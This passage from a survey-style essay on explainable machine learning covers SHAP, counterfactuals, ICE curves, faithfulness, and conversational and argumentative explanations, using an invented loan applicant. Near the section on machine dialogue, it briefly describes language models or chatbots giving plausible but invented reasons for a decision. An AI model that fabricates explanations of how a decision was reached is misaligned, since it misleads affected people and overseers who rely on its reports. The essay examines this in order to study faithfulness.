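# Argumentative and Conversational Explanations of Machine-Learning Predictions

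## Predictions, explanations and formats

A predictive model is a computer program that takes in facts about a case, called features, and outputs a number or a category. For a loan application, the features might include income, the length of the credit history and the debt ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to repaying debts. The output might be a score between 0 and 1, and the bank might approve every application that reaches a set threshold. In machine learning, a training procedure, rather than a programmer, creates the rule that turns features into a score, using records of past cases. The rule is often too long or too complex for a person to follow.

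The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of all reported uses. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A single tree is easy to read, but a person can't total several hundred of them in their head. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied it. A smaller 2026 survey by the same regulators found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and that only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

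### Who needs an explanation

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the person who receives an explanation the explainee. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort explainees into four groups by what they know and what they want to do next. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) A developer knows the technology well and the subject matter less well, and wants to find and repair faults in the model. A professional decision-maker, such as a loan officer or a doctor, knows the subject and has to decide what to do with the output, often quickly. An auditor knows something of both and checks whether the model is fair, robust and lawful. The person the decision is about usually knows the least about both and has the most at stake. The groups overlap, since a developer may also audit.

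Researchers have not studied the four equally. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies that tested explanations on users. People with formal medical training took part in 75 of them, and only three studies looked at how people who had lived with a particular health condition dealt with the explanations.

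### Feature attribution: dividing up a score

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to score loan applicants and approves those who score 0.50 or above. The average score is 0.60. One applicant scores 0.42, so the bank refuses the loan.

One way to explain the 0.42 is to give each feature a share of it. Such an explanation is a feature attribution, and the procedure that computes it is an explanation method. The method that recurs most in this field is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It was the most used method in the healthcare review, with 17 studies, and 64% of the AI-using firms in the 2024 Bank of England survey reported using it. For the applicant SHAP yields three shares: −0.20 for the short credit history, −0.10 for the debt ratio and +0.12 for income. Added to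 the average score, they give the applicant's own:

0.60 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.42

The shares come from a thought experiment in which the applicant's features become known one at a time. Before any are known, the expected score is the average, 0.60. Suppose that learning the short credit history first lowers the expected score to 0.44, a drop of 0.16. Suppose also that learning the debt ratio first lowers it to 0.54, and that then learning the credit history lowers it to 0.30, a drop of 0.24. The credit history lowers the score more in the second case because this model treats a short history as worse when the applicant also has heavy debts. Its effect therefore depends on what is already known, and since there is no reason to prefer one order, SHAP averages over all of them. Three features can come in six orders. The credit history comes before the debt ratio in three of these and after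 it in the other three, so its share is the average of −0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.20. Likewise, the debt ratio contributes −0.06 in half the orders and −0.14 in the other half, so its share is −0.10. Income, in this model, adds 0.12 whatever else is known.

That average is the Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a feature *i* out of *M* features the general formula is

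φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every combination of the other features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. Because the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, software usually estimates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

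Lundberg and Lee showed that, among all methods that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The shares must sum to the prediction; a feature missing from the input must get a share of zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes as much or more, its share must not fall. This result leaves open what it means for a feature to be "unknown". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the main choices. The software can fill in the unknown values from other applicants at random, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the known features. The two procedures are sure to agree only when the features are independent, and income and debt ratio are hardly independent.

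The comparison group matters just as much. If the bank compared the applicant with approved applicants only, and their average score were 0.72, the shares would have to sum to −0.30 instead of −0.18, for the same person and the same model. Other attribution methods make different choices. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order. A figure such as −0.20 therefore means little until the bank states what it compared the applicant with. The figure also describes only the model's arithmetic, so it does not show that a short credit history makes people default.

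### Counterfactuals and ICE curves: changing the input

The applicant may care less about how the score divides up than about how to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) start from that position in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and want an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what would have to change for a better result. They argue that none of this requires seeing inside the model. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, with everything else held constant. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with an income of £45,000.

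Suppose the search lowers the invented applicant's debt ratio from 45% in steps of five percentage points. The bank still refuses at 40%, where the score is 0.48, but approves at 35%, where it is 0.53. Ideally a counterfactual changes as little as possible, but Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change is not always the most useful, and that several different counterfactuals may serve a person better. A few more years of credit history might also have led to approval, but that doesn't help an applicant who needs the money now. Any such advice also holds only while the bank keeps the same model.

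An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the prediction for one person as a single feature varies and the rest stay fixed, whereas a counterfactual gives only one point. As the applicant's debt ratio falls from 45% to 40%, 35% and 25%, the prediction rises from 0.42 to 0.48, 0.53 and 0.60. Below 25% the curve flattens out, so paying off more debt would barely raise the prediction.

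Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) devised these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* because the older partial dependence plot, which averages the curves of all individuals, can hide what happens to each of them. They demonstrated the problem on 1,000 simulated cases, where a feature raised the outcome for about half and lowered it for the rest. The averaged plot was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter, but the individual curves showed a clear rising group and a clear falling group.

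The numbers from different methods can look deceptively alike. Lowering the debt ratio to 35% gains the applicant 0.11, and SHAP gives the debt ratio a share of −0.10, but the near match is an accident. The 0.11 compares two debt ratios for this applicant. The −0.10 compares knowing the applicant's debt ratio with not knowing it, averaged over the orders of discovery. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, used the same three methods on a credit decision and asked four questions of each. Applied to the invented applicant, the questions come out like this:

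| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE curve for the debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features weighed most in this score? | Credit history, then income, then debt ratio | Cannot answer | Cannot answer |
| Did the debt ratio of 45% raise or lower the score? | Lowered it by 0.10 | Cannot answer | Cannot answer |
| How does the score move as the debt ratio rises or falls? | Cannot answer | Cannot answer: it gives a single point | The curve shows it |
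| What change would win approval? | Cannot answer | A debt ratio of 35% | A debt ratio of 35%, read off the curve |

No column is complete. An explanation's scope is the set of questions it can validly answer. Charts don't show where this scope ends, so readers often use them to answer questions outside it.

### One content, several formats

The content of an explanation is the output of an explanation method, and its format is the form in which that content reaches the explainee. Dhar and colleagues note that the same SHAP values can appear as a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' analysis likewise separates how a system generates an explanation from what the user sees. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) expresses this separation as U = f(E(A, M, S), C). An encoder E turns a list of attributions A into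 a message in a modality M (text or voice) and a style S (brief, detailed or by analogy), and a user with cognitive capacity C forms an understanding U. An experimenter can then hold A fixed, vary M and S, and observe how U changes.

Here are the applicant's three SHAP values as a bar chart, where each block stands for 0.02:

```
                              lowers   |  raises
Short credit history  -0.20 ██████████ |
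Income                +0.12            | ██████
Debt ratio            -0.10      █████ |
```

The same content could be written as a sentence: "Your score was 0.42, below the average of 0.60, because your short credit history and your debt ratio lowered it more than your income raised it."

A conversational explanation gives its content in pieces, as the applicant asks for it. When the applicant asks why the score is so low, the system replies that the short credit history lowered it by 0.20, more than any other feature did. The system mentions that income added 0.12 only if the applicant then asks whether anything counted in their favour.

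The content can also be presented as two opposed arguments. For example, the argument for approving an applicant may be that their income raises the score by 0.12, and the argument against may be that a short credit history and a high debt ratio together lower it by 0.30. Researchers extend such pairs into argument graphs, in which arguments attack and support one another with numerical strengths.

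The four versions do not all contain the same information. The chart and the arguments both leave out the average score of 0.60, and without it a reader cannot work out the decision. If the average had been 0.70, the same two arguments would have led to a score of 0.52 and an approval. Method and format are separate choices, but a careless choice of format can leave out part of the content without anyone noticing.

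### Faithfulness

It can also replace the content with something false. Suppose the bank's software tells the applicant in a letter that their income was too low. The letter is easy to believe, since banks do refuse people for that reason, but in this case income raised the score. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

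Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

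Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. A common test, erasure, is to remove a feature that the explanation ranks highly and see whether the prediction changes. With the hypothetical figures above, removing the credit history changes the applicant's expected score by 0.24, removing the debt ratio changes it by 0.14, and removing income changes it by 0.12. Erasure and SHAP both rank the credit history first, but erasure ranks the debt ratio above income, while SHAP ranks it below. Both calculations are correct. They differ because erasure counts the whole joint effect of short history and heavy debt towards whichever of the two is removed, whereas SHAP splits it between them. Disagreements like this support Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Since every explanation loses something by simplifying the model, they want researchers to ask whether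 it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

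## Why explanation is said to be a conversation or an argument

A bank with faithful results for the refused applicant would still have to choose which of them to report. Three SHAP values, a counterfactual and an ICE curve are more than one answer needs. Practitioners say they want to ask questions and get the relevant part, but the case for dialogue also rests on a theory of how people explain things to one another. In outline:

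1. A person who asks why something happened has an alternative in mind: why this and not that?
2. The right answer depends on the alternative and on what the person already knows.
3. The explainer often cannot tell either of these from the question alone.
4. Explainer and explainee therefore need an exchange that brings both to light.

### Explanation as conversation

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". The answer is whatever differs between the event and the alternative, and anything they share is treated as background. One of Hilton's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The seals and the cold both contributed to the accident, and which one to cite depends on the question. The seals explain what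 was wrong with the shuttle's design, while the cold explains why this launch failed when earlier ones had not.

The loan applicant's questions work the same way. A full answer to "Why did the bank refuse me?", which names no alternative, gives the whole sum: the average score of 0.60, the three SHAP values and the threshold of 0.50. An answer to "Why did the bank refuse me and not approve me?" needs only the factors that separate this application from a successful one, which are the short credit history and the debt ratio. It leaves out income because income counted in the applicant's favour.

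To choose between those, the bank needs to know which successful application the applicant has in mind. It might be from a colleague who has the same income and debt ratio but a longer credit history, and who scored 0.66. The credit history then accounts for the whole difference of 0.24. Or it might be the applicant's own application from a month earlier, which scored 0.53, before a car loan raised their debt ratio from 35% to 45%. Their credit history was just as short then, so the answer is the debt ratio. The bank's SHAP values give neither answer, because they compare the applicant with the average applicant.

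Hilton adds that explanations follow the rules of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out as four maxims. A cooperative speaker says only what they have grounds to believe (quality), gives as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keeps to the point (relation) and speaks clearly (manner). An explainer therefore has to diagnose the cause and then fit the explanation to the question and the listener. The maxims can conflict. "Something about the booster rocket" was very likely to be true of the Challenger disaster but too vague to be useful, and each more precise version was more likely to be wrong.

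Hilton's experiments support keeping the two jobs apart. In one story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated "because the hammer hit it" as less relevant and less informative, but they believed it as much as before. In another story, a factory worker blames the factory for his lung cancer. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that the disease ran in his family, they doubted that his explanation was true. A true explanation can therefore be of little use to its listener, so faithfulness alone does not make an explanation good.

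Miller brought this work to AI researchers in a survey of more than 250 social science publications. It mainly concludes that explanations are contrastive (they answer "why this and not that?"), selected (people give one or two of very many causes) and social (people adapt their explanations to what they think the other person believes). In one experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. They chose causes they thought their listener didn't know about, so their explanations of the same event differed depending on the listener.

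Too much information can also weaken an explanation. The psychologists Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because participants assumed that anything the experimenters told them must matter. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when participants knew the facts had been chosen at random. A bar chart that lists every feature could likewise lead people to give less weight to the important ones.

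The theory does not cover every explainee. Miller's survey concerns everyday explanations of single events, and he reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a contrast. A developer, an auditor or someone who is merely curious may want the whole causal story. The exchange also does not have to be verbal. Miller points out that people can ask a question by selecting part of a picture, and that the answer can be a picture too. An explanation dashboard that let the applicant pick the comparison case would meet much of what the theory requires without a chatbot.

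### Explanation as argument

Explanation is said to be an argument because people who explain something often have to defend it against disagreement. According to one influential theory, reasoning also exists mainly to produce and weigh arguments. If both claims are true, explanations in the form of arguments should suit the way people think and give them something to challenge.

In *Explaining in conversation*, Antaki and Leudar (1992) analysed one conversation and found that most statements that looked like reports of causes in fact backed up claims. Miller repeats their example, "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This is an explanation for a listener who knows the water is hot, but an argument that the water must be hot for one who doubts it.

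The applicant knows that the bank refused the loan, so "we refused you because your credit history is short" explains the refusal. "You are a poor risk because your credit history is short" is an argument, since the applicant may believe they are a good risk. They might answer that they repaid loans abroad for ten years. That answer disputes whether the bank should rely on the score, but it doesn't show that the SHAP value of −0.20 is wrong. Miller separates explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how a person or program reached it.

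*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) gives the broader theory, arguing that reasoning evolved mainly to let people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. The paper starts from the claim that communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers, so listeners must guard against false information. They judge how far to trust the speaker and check whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker who cannot rely on trust can still offer premises that the listener accepts and show that the conclusion follows from them. A bank is in this position with a refused applicant, who has little reason to take its word. As evidence for the theory, the paper points out that people do poorly on standard reasoning problems but do well when the same problems arise in an argument.

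But skill at argument does not make people accurate. According to Mercier and Sperber, skilled arguers look for support for their own views rather than for the truth, so a list of arguments may only help people defend what they already thought. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but argues that it later came to serve reflective thinking and important decisions. If so, we can infer little from its origin about which format suits a person deciding alone.

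Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as arguments in conflict or support, have built on both works. *A Little of That Human Touch* (Rago, 2024) cites them for the view that all human reasoning, and most of what people say in explanations, is argumentative. Both sources establish less than that, since Mercier and Sperber call argument the main function of reasoning but allow for others, and Antaki and Leudar studied a single conversation. Rago also acknowledges that user studies are still needed to confirm the supposed advantages for users.

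In *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) offer the more modest reason that the positive and negative shares in a feature attribution can already be read as reasons for and against the output. But the applicant gains little if the bank only relabels −0.20 as an argument against approval. The label matters more if the applicant can argue back and change something.

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) want systems to reach their decisions through the arguments themselves. In their medical example, a program recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. If a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the program recalculates and may withdraw its advice. Vasileiou and colleagues argue that most explanation methods leave the model's reasoning fixed, even when users can ask what-if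 questions. The bank's scoring model has the same limit, and its score will stay at 0.42 even if the applicant wins the argument about the loans abroad.

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) defines explanation as settling a disagreement between a machine and a person. In its experiments, which used simulated people, the strongest argument was not always the most effective at settling the disagreement. Settling a disagreement is a doubtful goal for an explanation, because a person can also end one by giving in to a wrong prediction.

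### Dialogue in early expert systems

AI researchers were building explanatory dialogues decades before the current interest in them. They wanted to explain expert systems, which are programs that apply specialist knowledge, often in the form of hand-written rules. These programs traditionally produced explanations by displaying prewritten text or translating their own code into English. Swartout tried to improve on these methods in a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that edited records of a program's inferences helped developers find faults but were of limited value to most users. Gilbert reported that researchers were turning to dialogue so that users could help decide what the explanation was about.

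Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, complained that expert systems could not clarify an explanation that the user had misunderstood or answer a follow-up question in context. Their own system recorded the goal, plan and assumptions behind each explanation, and used that record to decide what to say next when the user was still confused. Moore and Swartout's *Pointing* (1990) proposed letting users point to the part of an explanation they wanted clarified. This reduced the program's need to interpret questions that referred to both the subject and the conversation.

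Cawsey (1991), in *Generating Interactive Explanations*, planned the content of an explanation separately from the course of the dialogue, so that the program could handle a user's interruption and then resume. Miller describes Cawsey's system, EDGE, as also keeping a model of what the user knew. It asked direct questions, such as whether the user knew a certain term, and drew inferences from requests for clarification. Cawsey tried it on only a few people, without a formal comparison, so the trial showed that such a dialogue was possible but gave little evidence of how well it worked.

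EDGE also explained complex principles to learners rather than explaining its own decisions. Miller suspects that later researchers neglected interaction because they were explaining machine-learning models, where the pressing problem was to simplify something opaque. An expert system could draw on rules that people had written, but with a gradient boosting model, an explanation method has to extract the content of an explanation from the model before any dialogue can begin.

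### From human dialogue to machine dialogue

Although people explain things to one another in dialogue, a dialogue with a machine may not inform them. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Miller quotes, described explaining an event as trying to convey information one already has about its causes. A loan officer who made the decision will usually have that information. A language model that receives only the application form and the score lacks it, but can still write a fluent reply that attributes the decision to the applicant's income. The applicant would find this hard to notice, because listeners normally assume that a speaker has grounds for what they say. This assumption of cooperation led people to read meaning into irrelevant facts about a student, and it could also make an invented reason credible.

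Human explainers are an imperfect standard too. Mercier and Sperber argue that people are unaware of the processes behind their intuitive judgments and tend to rationalise those judgments when they reason about them. For example, a loan officer who refused someone on a hunch might come up with a reason afterwards.

The main reply is that dialogue lets the explainee find and fill gaps in their understanding. Suppose the bank's software does run SHAP and tells the applicant that their short credit history lowered the score most. The applicant answers that they will ask for a pay rise and apply again. This suggests that they still see income as the obstacle, and the software can correct them at once, which a printed chart could not do.

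This works only when someone notices the gap. An applicant who misreads the debt ratio's −0.10 as the amount they would gain by paying off their debts doesn't know to ask about it. Asking them whether they understand may not reveal the mistake either. Miller reports that Douglas Walton, who has proposed formal rules for explanatory dialogues, wants the explainer to test the explainee with further questions. The reply therefore supports systems that ask questions as well as answer them, as EDGE did, but only trials can show whether people end up better informed.

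Researchers in human-computer interaction say that many current systems do much less than this. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) object that much of the work on conversational explanation treats conversation mainly as a way of delivering content. In their view, timing, tone, earlier exchanges and the repair of misunderstandings shape what people take from an explanation, so researchers should study them as part of the explanation. In one of their scenarios, a student called Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation, which doesn't address her confusion about which term to isolate first. In another, 72-year-old Margaret asks a health app what possible problem it had detected, receives a list of clinical measurements and says nothing to her doctor.

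Mathur and Desai built these scenarios from interactions that already occur, but did not test them in an experiment. Kimi's case is the more persuasive because the tutor could discover her confusion only through an exchange. Margaret might have needed only one message in plainer words.

Their third scenario suggests that a more attentive conversation can also mislead. David tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is bringing a child. When he asks about its recommendation, the assistant cites both facts. He is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether those facts influenced the recommendation or the assistant put the reason together afterwards. The loan applicant could face the same problem. If they mentioned a recent house move, a chatbot might tell them that the move had counted against them. The reply would seem attentive but would be false, because the scoring model uses only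 credit history, debt ratio and income.

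## What people ask about a prediction, and which methods answer

Researchers have studied what people ask about predictions by asking designers of AI products what their users want to know, recording what people type into a chatbot, and interviewing professionals who already work with explanations. The lists of questions overlap, but they differ depending on how the researchers compiled them.

### Collecting the questions

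Much of the later work starts from the question bank in *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020). The team worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer, then added three more types of question, about a model's training data, output and performance, for a total of nine categories. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, most of whom worked on different products. The interviewees first listed their users' questions from memory and then went through the categories on cards.

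The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the team set aside 22 that made sense for only one product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means, and how other people have experienced the system.

The researchers learned what users ask second-hand, by interviewing designers at one company. Users of every product asked why the AI had given a particular output, usually after a surprising result, and the designers often ranked this question highest. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance lowest, partly because lay users find accuracy figures hard to interpret. They recalled only three user questions about what would happen if the input were different. Most of the question categories came from existing methods, so it is not surprising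 that methods exist to answer them.

Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, recorded users directly. Their chatbot discussed a model that predicted whether a given passenger would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. Users could enter their own details or play a ready-made character, and they could ask anything, including questions the chatbot couldn't answer. After removing irrelevant and very short chats, the researchers had 621 conversations from two weeks of use. They counted how many contained each type of question:

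| Type of question | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Why? | 73 |
| What if? | 72 |
| What do you know about me? (suggested by a button) | 57 |
| Questions about the data | 54 |
| Which features matter? | 31 |
| How can I improve my chances? | 24 |
| How do groups compare, such as men and women? | 22 |
| Who has the best or worst chance? | 20 |
| Questions about the model itself, including its accuracy | 14 |
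| Why do these two passengers get different predictions? | 1 |

The last row is consistent with Hilton's claim that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than", because "Why is my chance so low?" implies a comparison without naming it. When users compared passengers, they more often did so through follow-ups such as "What about Jack?"

What-if questions were almost as common as why-questions, although the IBM designers had hardly come across them. A likely reason is that this chatbot could answer them, using ICE-style curves, whereas few commercial products offered anything similar. If so, the questions people ask partly reflect what they expect a system to answer. Most users came from the data science community, and some may have seen a demonstration beforehand. Even so, the counts total only 368, so at least 253 of the 621 conversations contained no question of any listed type.

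For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about what they wanted from explanations. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 already used feature attributions from SHAP or from LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. They typically looked at the five to eight most influential features. Everyone liked getting some understanding of the model, but 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation. Twenty-four brought up dialogue before the interviewers did, and one more wanted it when asked.

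Twenty-four of them wanted such a dialogue to spare them from learning and writing commands, and 24 wanted it to state how accurate each explanation was. Twenty-three wanted it to keep the context so that they could ask follow-up questions, 21 wanted answers in real time, and 17 wanted the system to choose which explanation to run.

The request for accuracy concerns the faithfulness of the explanation, whereas the question bank's performance category covers how often the model's predictions are right. The wish to avoid commands comes from people who currently have to write them, which the loan applicant does not. The interviewees were comparing tools whose faults they knew with a dialogue system they could only imagine, so their enthusiasm is evidence of what frustrated them but not of whether dialogue would help.

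### From a question to a method

Even experienced users may need help with the choice of method. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built software to make it because practitioners often don't know which method to pick. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, wrote a guide for designers that matches each category of question to methods. Applied to the invented loan applicant, with the ICE curve added, it looks like this:

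| Question type | The applicant's version | What can answer it | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is my score only 0.42? | SHAP or LIME; rules that the case fits; similar cases with the same result | By SHAP: credit history −0.20, debt ratio −0.10, income +0.12 |
| Why not | Why did the bank refuse me and not approve me? | Counterfactuals; typical approved applicants | The debt ratio was 45%; at 35% the bank would have approved |
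| How to get another result | What can I change to get the loan? | Counterfactuals limited to what the applicant can change | Lower the debt ratio to 35% |
| How to keep this result | If I get approved at 35%, how far can my debt ratio rise again? | Rules or ranges within which the result stays the same | To a limit somewhere between 35% and 40% |
| What if | What if my debt ratio were 40%? | ICE curve | A score of 0.48, still a refusal |
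| How in general | How does the model score people? | Feature importance across all applicants; a simple tree or set of rules that approximates the model | A ranking of features, or a few rules |
| How accurate | How often is the model wrong? | Tests on past cases; an uncertainty estimate for each prediction | An error rate, or a range around 0.42 |
| What data | Whose loans did the model learn from? | Documentation of the training data | The source, size and gaps of the records |
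| What output | What does the bank do with my score? | Documentation of the model's use | It approves scores of 0.50 or above |

No method computes the answers to the last two questions from the model. Someone at the bank has to write them down.

"Why" and "why not" questions need different methods. One IBM interviewee complained that LIME could attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would sell better. Counterfactuals can help answer both "why not" and "how to get another result", but only answers to the second have to leave out changes that a loan applicant can't make, such as a longer credit history.

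The table also omits some of the methods' weaknesses. A simple tree that approximates the model can answer several types of question, but Liao and colleagues warn that the approximation may not hold for a particular case. The 2021 guide lists partial dependence plots for what-if questions, but these can hide how the prediction changes for an individual, so the applicant needs their own ICE curve.

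Liao and colleagues intended the guide as one step in a design process. Designers first collect users' questions, along with the reasons for asking and what a good answer would look like. They then group the questions, decide which matter most, choose methods with engineers, and build and test a design. The team tried this process on a system that predicted patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. Nine doctors and research nurses asked 54 questions, between three and 12 each. Experience with AI affected the number and range of their questions. One participant with extensive experience asked 12, including which algorithm made the predictions and why the developers had chosen it.

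She also asked whether she could adjust a patient's care to reduce the risk. The team classed this as a question about how to get a different result, but a counterfactual would answer it only partly. It identifies changes that would lower the predicted risk, but those changes might not make the patient healthier. The loan applicant does not have this problem, because getting the loan depends on the score itself.

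### Role, knowledge and goal

Researchers often sort people by role to predict what they will ask, much as Dhar and colleagues do with their four groups. *GFGE* (2026), a conceptual paper, also takes this approach and suggests that a developer may inspect the data or the model's structure, a domain expert may ask whether a prediction agrees with what is known in the field, and an affected person may ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it.

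However, a user's role is only a rough guide to what they will ask. The IBM designers said that questions also depended on why the user was asking, how urgent or critical the decision was, and the stage of use. For example, users tended to ask about training data when they first encountered a system and about individual predictions when something unexpected happened. People in one role can also have several goals. *Position* (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of the respondents, 58.8% aimed to understand patterns in data, 58.8% to increase trust, and 52.9% to debug, while only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so many projects must have had more than one goal.

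In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) propose describing what people know separately from what they need. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge of theory, instrumental knowledge of how to use tools, and personal knowledge from experience. A person can have each kind about machine learning, about the subject of the data (such as lending), or about the wider social setting. They divide needs into long-term goals, immediate objectives and tasks. The two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, underlie seven objectives, which include improving the model, deciding how to act on its output and contesting a decision. People pursue these objectives through tasks such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable.

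The invented applicant shows why the separation is useful. If they were a statistician, they could read a SHAP chart as easily as the bank's developers, but they would still want to know how to get the loan. If they then suspected that the bank had recorded their debts wrongly, they would still be an applicant, but their goal would change to contesting the decision, and they would need to see the figures the bank had used. People in different roles can also share an objective. Suresh and colleagues point out that lawyers, judges and activists may also want to contest a decision, and that an auditor may want as much detail about a single case as a developer does.

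They also use lending to argue that an explanation needs social context. In their view, an account of a loan decision is incomplete if it describes the model and its data but omits the policies that shaped the data, such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to residents of certain neighbourhoods. None of the methods in the table would supply that history.

The extra precision makes the scheme harder to use. Combining three kinds of knowledge, three subjects and seven objectives gives 63 possibilities, even for people who have only one kind of knowledge. A bank can tell from a login whether it is dealing with a loan officer or an applicant, but it would have to ask about their knowledge and goals. Suresh and colleagues developed the scheme from published work and checked that it could describe the users in 58 papers, but they didn't test whether it leads to better explanations. A sensible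 compromise might be to start with a person's role and adjust to the questions they ask.

### Questions about what the model leaves out

An applicant who repaid loans abroad for ten years might ask why their score doesn't reflect those repayments. SHAP can't explain this, because foreign loans are not among the model's features.

*Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) found that patients often ask this kind of question about a public website that estimates a person's chance of having a baby through in vitro fertilisation. In 31 comments that 22 patients left over about four years, the most common theme, apart from problems with the interface, was why the model didn't use some personal factor. One patient had severe endometriosis, which she couldn't enter on the website, and assumed that her real chances were lower than the estimate.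 The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict a live birth, and they didn't explain this on the website. Kuźba and Biecek's users likewise asked the Titanic chatbot about features that its model lacked, such as nationality and race.

Sivaprasad and colleagues distinguish four reasons for such a gap, which call for different answers. In the applicant's case, the bank may have tested foreign loans and found they made no difference. It may have relied on earlier research showing they were unimportant. It may know they matter but have too few records to learn from, or it may never have considered them. Only the last two give the applicant grounds to think the score leaves out something important.

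People deciding whether to adopt a whole system ask even broader questions. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered an Austrian system that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work, and half considered a wristband that detects when an older person falls. They could question a researcher for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt the system. Of the 388 questions the researchers counted, 158 were about the system's background or use, such as why an agency wanted it and whether someone could correct its mistakes. Only six were about how it would handle a particular case. The vote invited broad questions, so a person who had just received a refusal would probably ask a different mix of questions.

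Studies from 2025 identified more basic needs. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) recorded non-experts discussing explanations of an image classifier and counted 87 generic questions, such as "What is a deep learning model?" A literature review in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) concluded that people want to understand the input features and their range of values as well as the model. The applicant, for instance, may not know how the bank calculates a debt ratio or whether 45% is high. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) collected questions from people in the role of passengers in self-driving cars and reported that few, if any, existing explanation methods could answer them.

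### Questions that people do not think to ask

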